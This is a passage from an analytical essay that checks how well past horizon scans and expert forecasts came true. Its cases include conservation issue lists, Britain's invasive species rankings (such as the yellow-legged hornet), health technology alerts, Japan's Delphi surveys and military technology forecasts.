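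A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If one car in 15 is replaced each year, and the electric share of sales doubled every two years to reach 5% in 2020, the shares for 2010 to 2020 add up to about 17 percentage points. Dividing by 15 gives the electric share of all cars, about 1.1%, which is roughly half of what the projection implied. If we assume more generously that the share of sales rose in a straight line from zero in 2010, the result is 1.8%, still below 2%.

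So the world probably fell short of the projection in 2020. If electric cars made up about 9% of sales in 2021, between the figures for 2020 and 2022, the same calculation gives them about 1.7% of all cars at the end of 2021 and 2.6% at the end of 2022. The world would then have passed 2% in 2022, about two years late.

The panel was right to expect electric cars to spread, and two years is a small error for a warning of this kind. But its forecast could be judged "far exceeded" on one measure and "missed" on the other. The right measure depends on the environmental effect. Exhaust emissions depend mainly on the cars already on the road, while demand for battery metals depends on new sales. If the panel had said in 2015 which effect concerned it, a reviewer would know which measure to use.

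### Artificial superintelligence

The 2016 list included artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. According to the panel's later summary, the entry pointed to potential applications and raised questions about how environmental considerations were being addressed. In the highlights of its 2026 article, the panel singles out artificial superintelligence as an issue that has developed rapidly.

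AI has advanced enormously since 2016. Conservationists now use it to identify species, process images and sound recordings, analyse data and draw maps, and three of the 15 issues on the 2026 list build on it. The conservation panel's job was to notice that AI, which many others were already discussing, would matter to conservation. It did so when some of its readers must have thought the subject far-fetched.

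However, the match is looser than the highlight suggests. The look-back's examples are tools that do particular jobs in conservation, and a program can be very good at telling bird calls apart without being superintelligent. The examples show that AI became important, which is a broader claim than the one in the issue's title.

The look-back also describes a consequence that the panel does not say it foresaw. As computers take over work that people used to do in the field, funding may go disproportionately to large organisations that can do research remotely. Smaller groups could lose out, and local knowledge and field skills could be lost too. The 2016 entry would have given a conservation manager good reason to follow developments in AI, but nothing in the panel's summary of it would have led the manager to protect the fieldwork budget.

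The 2026 article does describe a more direct environmental effect, AI's large demand for energy and water, in a separate entry on optical computer chips. The panel's 2016 question covered this, but it was broad enough to cover almost any environmental effect of AI, so the panel deserves only modest credit.

It would be fair to count the topic as a hit and give no score for the specific consequences. This is probably common in exploratory scans. A scan's contributors can identify the right unfamiliar technology ten years ahead, but people who have to act on it need to know what it will do.

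### Arctic fishing: a warning followed by an agreement

In 2016 the panel also warned that as sea ice retreated, fishing fleets might move into the central Arctic Ocean, where fishing was unregulated. An agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. Its signatories are Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Russia, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

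The scan correctly identified Arctic fishing as an issue that would soon need attention from governments. About five years after the list appeared, ten parties took the threat seriously enough to sign an agreement about it. It therefore seems unfair to record a false alarm just because unregulated fishing did not take off.

It is much harder to claim that the scan prevented anything. The panel does not say that its list influenced the agreement and gives no evidence that it did. Agreements among this many governments usually take years, so officials may have been working on this one before the list came out.

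It is also uncertain whether the agreement has prevented any fishing so far. Fleets might have stayed away for a while anyway if the ice was still dangerous or there were too few fish to cover the cost of the trip.

### What the scans missed

The organisers started the series because conservationists had failed to anticipate the arrival of biofuels. When President George Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon recall thinking that the field could have foreseen this if anyone had been looking.

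The obvious test of the scans is whether such surprises have become rarer since 2009. The reviews described above can't reveal issues the panel missed, because they all start from the panel's own lists. Wintle and colleagues say missed issues still need research.

The COVID-19 pandemic may count as a miss. The panel met to settle its list for 2020 in September 2019, a few months before the disease spread around the world, and none of the 15 issues is a pandemic. The panel looks for developments that are little known in conservation, so it could reasonably have left out the general risk of a pandemic, which was familiar. But the consequences for conservation, such as the sudden loss of income from wildlife tourism, were probably much less familiar and might have qualified.

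Another possible miss is the recent fall in funding for research and conservation. The cuts were too well known to qualify for the 2026 list, but an earlier list could have warned of them. The 2020 and 2025 lists don't mention them. Somebody would have to check the other editions before calling this a miss for the whole series.

Some issues reach a list only when they are well advanced. The 2026 list includes the plastic fibre-optic cables that military drones trail and leave on the ground, where they can entangle animals. By then, Ukraine and Russia were producing hundreds of thousands of these drones a year, and each kilometre of the Ukrainian front line may have had 2,900 km of abandoned cable. The entry could still help conservationists who had not heard of the problem, but it came too late to prevent much of it. A count of misses should treat late entries like this one separately.

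Issues that the panel never considered should also be separated from those it turned down. For the 2020 list, the panel discussed night-time olive harvesting, which affects songbirds roosting in the trees, but dropped it because the press had since reported it widely, not because it was unimportant.

The hardest part of a count would be deciding what qualifies as a match. At 15 issues a year, the 17 lists contain about 255 issues, and a generous enough reviewer could connect almost any event to one of them. The 2020 list, for instance, has an entry on the growth of traditional Asian medicine that mentions wild animal trafficking. The entry was about the survival of the hunted species and did not mention a risk of infection to people, but someone might still call it a partial warning of COVID-19 because some early theories about the origin of the disease involved trade in wild animals. A development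 should count as flagged only if the original text described it clearly enough that a reader at the time could have prepared for it.

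## Invasive species scans: a ranked list tested after ten years

In 2013 a panel of experts listed 92 species that seemed likely to reach Great Britain, establish themselves and harm native wildlife within ten years. By the end of 2022, 31 had arrived. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, checked all 92, a much firmer test than the look-backs in the global conservation series. The panel had started from a known pool of species, ranked its choices and set a deadline, so the reviewers could look for dated records of each species instead of debating whether an issue had become important.

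Nine of the ten highest-ranked species arrived. The ranking was much less informative further down the list, and nobody has yet tested whether the panel was right about harm.

### How the panel made its list

Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*. Twenty-eight specialists in five groups listed 591 species that were not established in Great Britain. They scored each species from 1 to 5 on its likelihood of arriving, of establishing and of affecting native biodiversity, then multiplied the three scores. They dropped any species that scored below 3 on any of these, which left 245. At a two-day workshop in April 2013, the participants compared species across the groups and cut the list to 93, though the paper names only 92.

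The experts had planned to rank every species individually but soon agreed that they couldn't. Only the quagga mussel, a freshwater mussel from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas, got its own rank, in first place. The next 29 species went into three bands (2–10, 11–20 and 21–30), and the rest formed an unranked group of medium risk. The experts could overrule the scores after discussion. Rough agar weed, for example, scored 100 out of 125 but ended up in the 21–30 band, below three species that had scored 75.

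### Arrivals by rank

| Rank in 2013 | Species | Arrived by end of 2022 | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 2 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 1 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 (24%) | 4 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) | 9 |

Ten species drawn at random from the 92 would have included three or four arrivals on average. Fewer than one in 5,000 such draws would have included nine or more, so the panel clearly chose its top ten better than chance.

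The evidence that the ranking predicted arrivals is weaker for ranks 11 to 30. Seven of those 20 species arrived (35%), compared with 24% of the unranked group. But a random draw of 20 species from the two groups combined (82 species) would include at least seven arrivals about a quarter of the time. The cumulative figures, 60% for the top 20 and 53% for the top 30, make the decline look smoother than it was, because both include the top ten.

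Rank is also an imperfect forecast of arrival because it reflects establishment and impact as well, so the panel's arrival score is a more direct test. Forty-six species had the highest arrival score of 5, and 22 of them arrived (48%, though Peyton and colleagues report 50%). By subtraction, 9 of the other 46 arrived, or 20%, so the score did separate likely arrivals from less likely ones. The round goby, a fish, was the only species in the top ten that failed to arrive and the only one of the ten with an arrival score below 5.

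Seventeen of the 31 arrivals are dated 2015 or earlier, less than three years after the workshop. Three of those are dated 2013, so they may have preceded the list. The panel was good at identifying species that were already close to arriving. That is useful to border inspectors, but the lead time is short for a ten-year scan.

### What counted as an arrival

An animal counted as having arrived if it reached Great Britain and got into the wild, so a single escaped pet could count. The reviewers used a stricter test for plants, treating arrival in the wild and establishment as the same thing, because botanists find it hard to tell from one visit whether a plant has established itself. The success rates of the five groups are therefore not fully comparable.

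| Group | Considered | Listed | Arrived | Established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land invertebrates | 43 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 2 |
| Vertebrates | 335 | 22 | 10 (45%) | 0 |
| Marine species | 59 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 |
| Plants | 113 | 23 | 5 (22%) | 4 |
| Freshwater invertebrates | 41 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 1 |

The definition matters a lot for the vertebrates. Ten arrived, including the raccoon, the striped skunk, the coati and two kinds of turtle, but none has established a population.

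Land invertebrates have the highest rate, perhaps because insects spread easily and people notice them more than they notice freshwater shrimps. The panel also knew so little about how most insects affect wildlife that it listed only species with good evidence of harm, and no parasitic insects. A short, cautious list like this tends to have a high success rate but miss many species.

Some of the 31 arrivals are debatable. The red lionfish counts as an arrival because somebody saw a lionfish, but nobody caught it or identified the species. Peyton and colleagues also count the veined rapa whelk and the Asian longhorn beetle. But when the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, which led the scans, announced a new list, it described the whelk as not yet recorded in Britain and the beetle as not yet recorded in the wild there (UKCEH (2025)). Without the whelk and the beetle, the overall rate would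 be 32% and the top ten would have eight arrivals.

Errors in the other direction are likely too. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Great Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

Where possible, the specialists who had led the groups in 2013 did the reviewing, so the panel was partly judging its own work. But dated records left less room for leniency than in the review of the 2010 conservation list.

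### Arrival and harm

The panel had predicted that each species would arrive, establish itself and do damage. Only nine of the 92 (10%) have arrived and established themselves. Officials eradicated another three or four (Peyton and colleagues give both numbers), and counting those would raise the figure to 13% or 14%. The 34% figure therefore overstates how often the whole prediction came true.

Nobody has checked the panel's predictions of harm. According to the study, 194 of the 2,016 non-native species established in Great Britain, or about 10%, harm wildlife or ecosystems. At that rate, about one of the panel's nine established species would be harmful, so if the panel was good at picking dangerous species, clearly more than one should turn out to be. Ten years may be too soon to tell. Oxford ragwort, for example, escaped from a botanic garden in the 1700s and only began to spread in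 the mid-1900s.

### What the list missed

Peyton and colleagues also searched the national database of non-native species and found 112 arrivals between 2013 and 2022 that were not on the list. The list had therefore included 31 of the 143 known arrivals, or 22%.

That is a harsh measure of sensitivity, because the panel deliberately left out species it considered harmless. In a quick review of the 112, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 may have negative effects and that the effects of another 22 were uncertain. If we count only the 24 as misses, the panel identified 31 of 55 potentially harmful arrivals, or 56%. If we also count the 22 uncertain species, it identified 40%. Both figures rely on current knowledge, and some of the evidence of harm may not have existed in 2013.

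Peyton and colleagues don't say whether any of the 499 rejected species arrived. This is the biggest gap in the study, but their figures give an upper limit. If all 112 unlisted arrivals were rejects, 22% of the rejects would have arrived, compared with 34% of the listed species. The panel would still have done better than a random choice from its pool, but its medium-risk species, at 24%, would have arrived only slightly more often than the rejects. (This assumes that the database counts species that return after an earlier appearance, as the reviewers did for the list.) Comparing the names of the 112 with the original pool would show how many the panel had rejected.

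The blood cockle *Tegillarca granosa* reached Britain although earlier scans had not listed it. Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of such omissions in *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, and call for a critical review of them. A reviewer could easily confuse it with the Kagoshima blood cockle, a different species that is on the 2025 list and has not yet reached Britain.

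Peyton and colleagues suggest four reasons why a panel might overlook a species: nobody had studied its effects, nobody knew how it might travel, nobody knew that people were trading it, or the panel had no specialist in that group. Organisers can fix the last by inviting more specialists, but the others are harder to fix. The study cites an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion, so a scan that depends on such histories will probably never identify much more than three quarters of them.

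### Would a simple rule have done as well?

A panel of 28 specialists takes a lot of time, so it is worth asking whether a lookup table could have replaced it. Peyton and colleagues tested five possible predictors of arrival within the 92 species. A species' way of feeding, its habitat and the number of routes by which it might travel had no significant effect. The other two did:

- **Earlier arrival.** A species that had already turned up in Britain without establishing had a 52% chance of arriving, against 23% for one that had not. Nineteen of the 31 arrivals had been recorded in Britain before.
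- **Presence nearby.** The chance of arrival rose with the number of Western European and Baltic countries, out of 16 countries and territories, that had records of the species before 2013.

By a rough calculation, flagging every species on the list with an earlier British record would have predicted arrivals as well as the panel's highest arrival score did. The model's percentages imply that this rule would have flagged about 38 species, and half of them (19) arrived. The panel gave its highest arrival score to 46 species, and about 48% of them arrived.

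It does not match the top ten, where the panel was right nine times. But a rule based on neighbouring countries might have come close, because several of the top ten were already living nearby. In 2013 the quagga mussel was well established in the Netherlands, the yellow-legged hornet was spreading through France, and Germany had two populations of raccoons with 200,000 to 400,000 animals.

These comparisons make the rules look better than they are, because the panel had already picked the 92 species from a pool of 591. A rule applied to the whole pool could have flagged many species that never came. The comparisons are also somewhat circular, because experts are more likely to know about, and list, a species that lives nearby, and people may look harder for one that has turned up before. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2025) have published the data for all 92 species under the same title as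 their study, so anyone could test a neighbour rule on the shortlist. A fair test would need the same data for the 499 species the panel rejected.

Neither rule predicts harm, which is where expert judgement might add most. Checking whether a species is invasive elsewhere could also help there. PlantNetwork, in a note on an earlier British scan of plants, calls this the best predictor of which species will become invasive. On present evidence, a simple rule could probably have replaced much of the panel's work on predicting the arrival of species ranked below the top ten. Such rules require the same event to have happened before or nearby, which is often not the case for a new risk from AI.

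### The repeats of 2019 and 2025

The organisers repeated the scan in December 2019 and again in March 2025. The 2025 list has 145 species in three bands (1–20, 21–50 and 51–145). The experts now record their confidence in each score and rate the effects on human health and the economy. They also consider garden plants, which the 2013 panel left out.

Because the new list is longer, a reviewer in 2035 should compare the bands with each other as well as report the total. The reviewer will also need a new definition of success, because the top 20 includes the hornet, the raccoon, the Asian shore crab and American water-milfoil, which Peyton and colleagues already count as arrivals. These species are still on the list because they have not established themselves. People report the hornet every year, so another sighting would not test the panel's predictions.

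Policy can change a forecast. In 2019 the panel gave the American bullfrog an arrival score of 5. In 2025 it lowered the score to 4 and left the bullfrog out of the top 20, because an EU-wide ban on sales had closed off the pet trade as a route.

### The yellow-legged hornet

Yellow-legged hornets, also called Asian hornets, hunt honeybees and other pollinating insects. They reached France in 2004. After the 2013 scan ranked them in its top ten, the authorities put them on an alert list, set up surveillance and asked the public to report sightings. The first confirmed hornet in Great Britain appeared in 2016. Biological Records Centre's *Documenting non-native species in Great Britain* describes the alert system, whose staff aim to respond to each report within 24 hours. Most reports turn out to be of native European hornets.

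The government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) dealt with one or two yellow-legged hornet sightings and nests a year until 2022, then destroyed 72 nests in 2023, according to its *Yellow-legged Hornet monitoring and eradication in the UK* (2025). The Scottish Government's *Bee Health Improvement Partnership (BHIP) Annual Report 2025* counts 161 confirmed nests in 2025, out of 270 since 2016, and reports that inspectors destroyed them all. By 23 July 2026 there had been 62 sightings and 16 nests that year, broadly in line with the year before, according to *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged hornets* (2026) from BALI, a landscaping trade body.

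As far as anyone can tell, the hornets have still not established themselves. Genetic analysis of destroyed nests suggests that many of the incursions are new introductions rather than offspring of a large British population. But APHA's *Every sighting matters!* (2026) warns that eradication becomes much less likely once there are more nests than the agency's teams can trace. Members of the public reported 29 of the 34 entries on the National Bee Unit's official list for the first half of 2026 (National Bee Unit, 2026), and beekeepers reported the other five.

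This is much better evidence of prevention than the conservation scans could offer. Officials took specific action before the hornet could spread, whereas it did spread in much of mainland Europe. It is fair to score the listing as a hit for predicting the hornet's arrival and, provisionally, as a warning that helped prevent its establishment.

However, the scan deserves only part of the credit. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the government's Non-Native Species Secretariat had already coordinated contingency plans after hearing that the hornet was in France. Britain would probably have responded without the list, though perhaps with less publicity. Nobody had anticipated the hornet's arrival in France.

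Even successful eradication is only an indirect measure of whether the scan achieved its purpose. Saccone (2026), in *Securing the future for UK pollinators*, reports that a cross-party group of British parliamentarians wants to judge success mainly by whether native pollinators recover, not just by how many invaders inspectors remove.

The case for prevention is weaker for raccoons, because people have recorded them in the wild in Britain since the 1970s, and they had gone about forty years without establishing before anyone put them on a list. Helen Roy, who led the scans, was asked whether the warnings had been unnecessary, since there is no sign of raccoons breeding in Britain. She replied that the lack of breeding was a sign that scanning works (Discover Wildlife's *Raccoons among invasive species that could threaten British wildlife*).

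## Health technology programmes and national Delphi surveys

Most new drugs and devices go through trials and licensing, so people scanning for new health technologies can choose from known candidates, as the British panel on invasive species could. But recent follow-ups of their scans have checked whether an agency later took up the technologies they flagged, which is an easier test than impact. Japan's long-range technology surveys allow a harder test, because respondents estimated when each technology would arrive. By 2009, about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. But 20 years after each survey, only 10% to 28% had come true in full.

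### Spain and England: what the agencies took up

RedETS, Spain's network of health technology assessment agencies, scans for new technologies other than drugs. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) counted 338 technologies identified from 2016 to 2023 and checked for full assessments, the detailed reviews that help a health service decide whether to adopt a technology. A preliminary analysis covered the technologies from the scan's three main sources (the biomedical press, the PubMed database and industry), which made up about two thirds of the list. Of these, 31% had full assessments, and the scanners had identified all the assessed technologies three years earlier.

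The 31% probably understates the eventual rate. If the scanners identified technologies at an even pace and each assessment came three years later, only those identified from 2016 to 2020 could have had an assessment by the end of 2023, and about half of them did. However, the figure doesn't measure what the scan missed, because it covers only technologies on the scanners' own list.

In England, the Innovation Observatory alerts the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which medicines to fund, to new medicines. In *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (2023), Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues at the Observatory followed the 693 topics it submitted between April 2017 and October 2021, each covering one medicine for one condition. NICE prioritised 94% of them. By November 2021 it had published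 guidance on 70 (10%), and work on another 137 (20%) had stopped. The two main reasons were that companies chose to withdraw a licence application or not to send NICE any evidence. The third was problems with clinical trials.

Almost twice as many topics had therefore stopped as had led to guidance. This comparison is biased towards stopped topics, because a topic can stop at any time, whereas guidance takes time to produce. A standard appraisal takes at least 245 days, and the Observatory sent its briefings 17 to 20 months before the expected licence. If none of the stopped topics restarts, between 11% and 79% of prioritised topics could end in guidance.

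About 85% of the topics with published guidance concerned medicines that already had a licence for another use. These are much easier for scanners to anticipate than new medicines, so the results may be weak evidence of their ability to spot something unfamiliar.

### Why assessment is a weaker test than impact

NICE's 94% figure shows that the Observatory knows which topics NICE wants. The two were likely to agree, because the Observatory submits only topics that it thinks fit NICE's remit, and NICE finds topics partly through the Observatory's briefings. When experts judged impact instead, at an earlier UK centre, the positive predictive value was only 14%.

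Assessment also happens before a technology has had most of its effects. Khan and colleagues count guidance as published even if NICE advised against the medicine. A medicine that NICE recommends may still reach few patients, and a device may spread through hospitals without a full assessment.

Still, it is reasonable to judge an alert service partly by whether the agency used its alerts. A better test would start from all the medicines that received a licence and measure how often NICE had a briefing early enough to prepare. Topics can also arrive too early, which was the most common reason NICE gave for sending topics back to the Observatory for further monitoring, as it did with 27 of them.

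### Forecasts of what health technologies would do

Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016), in *Past speculations of the future*, initially found only two studies that had checked the accuracy of forecasts about particular health technologies. One was the small Danish test of oncologists, who were good at recognising cancer drugs that would have little impact but missed 37% of the drugs that needed guidance.

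In the other, published in *Health Affairs* in 2015, Lerner and colleagues reviewed the ECRI Institute's forecasts about four technologies: single-room proton beam therapy, digital breast tomosynthesis (a newer kind of breast imaging), heart valve replacement through a catheter, and robot-assisted surgery. The forecasts covered patient use, adoption, and effects on health, finances and hospital operations. Fifteen of the 20 predictions were accurate.

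This is a tougher test than checking whether an assessment followed, because it measures what happened once the technologies were available. But the 20 predictions cover four technologies, so they are not 20 independent trials. If insurers refuse to pay for a treatment, the predictions about its use, adoption and finances may all fail.

Lerner and colleagues blamed the errors on a lack of information about when the technologies would become available, unusual licensing and reimbursement decisions, and unpredictable reimbursement rates. None of these causes concerns whether a technology works. In England, too, the most common surprises came from companies' decisions rather than failed trials. Horizon scanners may therefore learn more from the people who license, sell and pay for a technology than from another panel of clinicians.

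Parente and Anderson-Parente report a similar success rate for a long-term Delphi on health, which was right on 14 of 18 items (78%). With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 91%, and there is no baseline for comparison.

Nobody has checked most of the other long-range health forecasts. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues extracted 685 predicted technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. The forecasts looked 11.6 years ahead on average, so many of the predicted dates have passed.

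### Japan's national Delphi surveys

Since 1971 Japan has surveyed experts about every five years on the science and technology of the next 30 years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over with the fifth survey. Each topic is a short statement, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Over two rounds, experts rate its importance and estimate when it will be realised. The published forecast is the median year. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses.

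These Delphi surveys are closer to forecasts with dates attached than to horizon scans. In the twelfth and latest, NISTEP ran a separate horizon scan for early signs of change alongside the Delphi (黒木, *第12回科学技術予測調査*).

In 2009, twelve expert panels classed each topic from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The Japanese original, 横尾 (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, adds that they decided by consensus, so there is no measure of how far individual judges disagreed. The panels had been set up to prepare NISTEP's ninth survey, which makes them less independent than outsiders, though few members can have answered the first survey 38 years earlier.

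The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research body, compared the surveys about 20 years after each one in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). The table gives its results. The last column shows how many of the topics respondents had expected to come true soon.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Expected in the short term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
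| 1977 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

(The institute's chart shows 63% of the 1977 topics as partially realised. In NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), 63% is the share for full and partial realisation combined, so the table uses NISTEP's counts for that row.)

The share of fully realised topics fell by almost two thirds, but the forecasters did not necessarily get worse. The later surveys had far fewer topics that respondents expected to be realised soon, and more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering and is harder to judge.

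The "partially realised" class is large, and its criteria are lenient. It includes topics that came true only in part, and topics that came true on one reading but not another. In 2009, for instance, the panels gave this rating to a forecast that human efforts would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance. The 70% figure therefore means that something related to the topic happened in most cases, not that most of the forecasts were right.

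Reviews of the same survey can also reach different results. The institute reports that 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised by 1989, but NISTEP's next review, in 1996, gives 26%. Technologies rarely disappear once they exist, so the drop probably reflects different judges or a different selection of topics.

A more recent review, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), relied less on panel discussion. It covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first searched press releases and news articles for evidence, then sent the unclear topics to a network of experts, and finally had experienced specialists check the results. About 70% of the topics were again judged fully or partly realised, even though the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that the earlier review had judged unrealised.

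### Which Japanese topics came true

Success depended heavily on the field. In NISTEP's 1996 review, 25% of energy topics from the first survey and 24% from the second had come true at least partially. The figures were 82% and 83% in health and medical care, and 65% and 64% in information. The two surveys' results are similar partly because they shared some topics and the reviewers assessed both at the same time. The differences between fields are still a reason to be more sceptical of an energy forecast than a medical one in a new list.

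Even this ranking depends on how success is defined. If only full realisation counts, information topics beat health topics by 34% to 19% in the first survey and 42% to 17% in the second. Health topics often came true in part, whereas information topics more often came true either fully or not at all.

The respondents could tell likely topics from unlikely ones. For each of 72 topics in the first survey, at least 30% of respondents said it would never be realised. By 1996, only 19% of those 72 had come true at least partially, compared with 58% of all 644 topics. The second survey had 20 such topics, of which 10% had come true at least partially, compared with 53% of the full list. A scanning panel could easily ask whether each topic will ever be realised, and the answers might be more useful to a reader than another score for importance.

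Respondents' importance ratings had some predictive value. In the first survey, 78% of the topics rated most important came true at least partially, compared with 32% of those rated least important. In the second, the figures were 63% and 33%. Foresight may not fully explain the difference, since governments and companies are more likely to pay for research that experts call important.

These rates cover only the topics on the lists, so even a perfect rate would not show whether a technology had been left out. NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005) explains that experts chose topics for their potential and did not necessarily aim for systematic coverage. This can leave gaps, as the record on AI shows. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched every survey for topics that mention AI by name. They found 13 in 1987, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44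 in 2025. Some topics may have described AI in other words, but the experts who wrote the 2010 list apparently paid it little attention shortly before interest in it revived.

### Military technology forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked forecasts about the military technology of 2020 that a number of authors made in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. These included forecasts on unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Kott and Perconti rated their overall accuracy as quite high by several measures. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put it at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. Another version of the original paper, Kott's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, reports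 large differences between forecasts about gathering and processing information and those about other technologies.

This is encouraging for a horizon of 20 years or more, but part of the success may come from the way armed forces buy equipment. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major programme now commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic research. Some of the equipment of 2020 must therefore have been in development, or at least under discussion, at the time of the forecasts. A list of the programmes under way in 1995 might also have predicted that equipment well, and would be a good baseline.

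The forecasts also came from individual authors rather than a structured panel, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence about horizon scans. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists the 2018 study among several retrospective studies that share many limitations.

### How strict the tests were

| Exercise | What counted as success | Who decided | Result |
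|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Observatory | NICE prioritised the topic | NICE | 94% |
| RedETS | A full assessment followed | Spanish assessment agencies | 31% |
| ECRI Institute | The predicted use or effect was accurate | Lerner and colleagues | 15 of 20 |
| Japan, surveys 1–5 | The topic came true at least partially by 2009 | NISTEP's expert panels | About 70% |
| Japan, surveys 1–5 | The topic came true fully within about 20 years | Reviewers for successive surveys | 10–28% |
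| Military forecasts | Several definitions | Kott and Perconti | 76% or better |

The highest figure comes from the easiest test. The two Japanese rows cover the same forecasts, but their results differ widely because they use different definitions. The figures therefore don't show that military forecasters did better than Japanese scientists, or that the Observatory did better than RedETS.

A stricter test is not always more useful. A health service that wants time to prepare may care little whether a technology spread in exactly the predicted form, while a company about to build a factory for it will care a lot. None of these tests combines a precise criterion, a deadline, independent judges and a baseline. The Japanese surveys come closest to allowing such a test, because they recorded a predicted year for every topic. However, Yokoo explains that the 2009 panels did not compare predicted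 with actual years, because it is often hard to say when a topic came true.

### Late, or not at all

NISTEP's 1996 review does allow a rough check of timing. It groups the first survey's topics by forecast year:

| Forecast year | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partially realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
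| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

The forecast year is a median, so if the respondents were well calibrated, about half of the topics should have come true by that year. Of the topics forecast for 1991–1995, 35% had come true at least partially and 9% fully. In the second survey, the figures for the same years were 54% and 16%, so its respondents were about right on timing if partial success counts, but much too optimistic if only full success does.

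Some of the failed forecasts came true late. Topics dated 1980 or earlier had at least 16 extra years to come true, and most did in some form. But these were presumably also the easiest topics, so the extra time cannot explain the whole difference between the rows. Yokoo reports that about 30% of the topics in the first five surveys stay unrealised however much time passes, because they are not feasible within a few decades or are no longer worth pursuing.

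A topic can become unnecessary when something else meets the same need. In communications, this caused about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys. Respondents to the fifth expected almost every country to have an international ISDN network, a digital service over telephone lines, by 2004. They correctly expected demand for worldwide digital connections but were wrong about the technology. Reviewers should record such failures separately from topics that nobody wanted, because readers who prepared for the need would still have benefited.

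Respondents also expected some advances later than they happened, as has occurred in surveys about AI. In the fifth survey, they expected 46 life science topics to come true in 2010 or later, but the panels judged that 29 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo suggests that the Delphi method handles sudden breakthroughs poorly because a median doesn't reflect the few respondents who foresee them.

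For example, the 1971 respondents expected a technique for producing identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Just before the announcement, respondents to the sixth survey gave 2015 as the year for cloning livestock from body cells. That topic was about practical use, so the two dates are not strictly comparable, but the newer forecast gave readers little reason to expect that the science was about to succeed.

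A second round of questions may not correct such errors. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questionnaire changed the median year for about 20% of topics, usually making it two or three years later. For about half of the topics, the spread of answers narrowed to around five years. Agreement within five years does not show that the forecasts are accurate, since past forecasts have been wrong by decades.

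For a few topics, nobody can yet tell whether the technology is late or will never arrive. In 1977 respondents expected practical ways of preventing the spread of cancer within the body by 1993. From the third survey on, the topic appeared in two fields and got two dates, which moved from 1999 and 2003 to 2002 and 2005, then to 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, respondents expected a suitable drug by 2023 and general use by 2032. If the drug eventually arrives, the 1977 forecast will have been right about the technology but decades too early for a hospital that had planned around it.

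## Government and business risk lists: major events they missed or misjudged

Reviewers can look for misses in government and business risk lists by starting from major events, such as the 2020 pandemic. The World Economic Forum and the British government partly foresaw it. The Forum's yearly risk reports and the government's risk assessments had both included infectious disease for more than a decade. But by 2020 the Forum's respondents ranked it fairly low, and the British government, which ranked a pandemic as the top risk, had planned for a different disease.

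### How to search for misses

Death statistics, national accounts and histories of the period are good independent sources of events to check risk lists against. Before reading the old lists, the reviewer sets a threshold for a major event, such as 100,000 deaths or a recession in most rich countries. The reviewer then searches each edition for each event's name and its consequences, because a panel that never wrote "pandemic" may have written about hospitals running out of beds. For each match, the reviewer records the wording, the rank and when the panel gave its scores, which may be months before the report came out.

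Broad risk categories make it too easy to match a forecast to later events. The World Economic Forum's 2020 report listed "global governance failure" among its ten most likely risks, a category that would fit events in almost any bad year.

People remember the pandemic, the 2008 financial crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly because they came as a surprise. These events can therefore show how risk lists fail, but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would require every event above the threshold, including those that surprised nobody.

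### Infectious disease in the Global Risks reports

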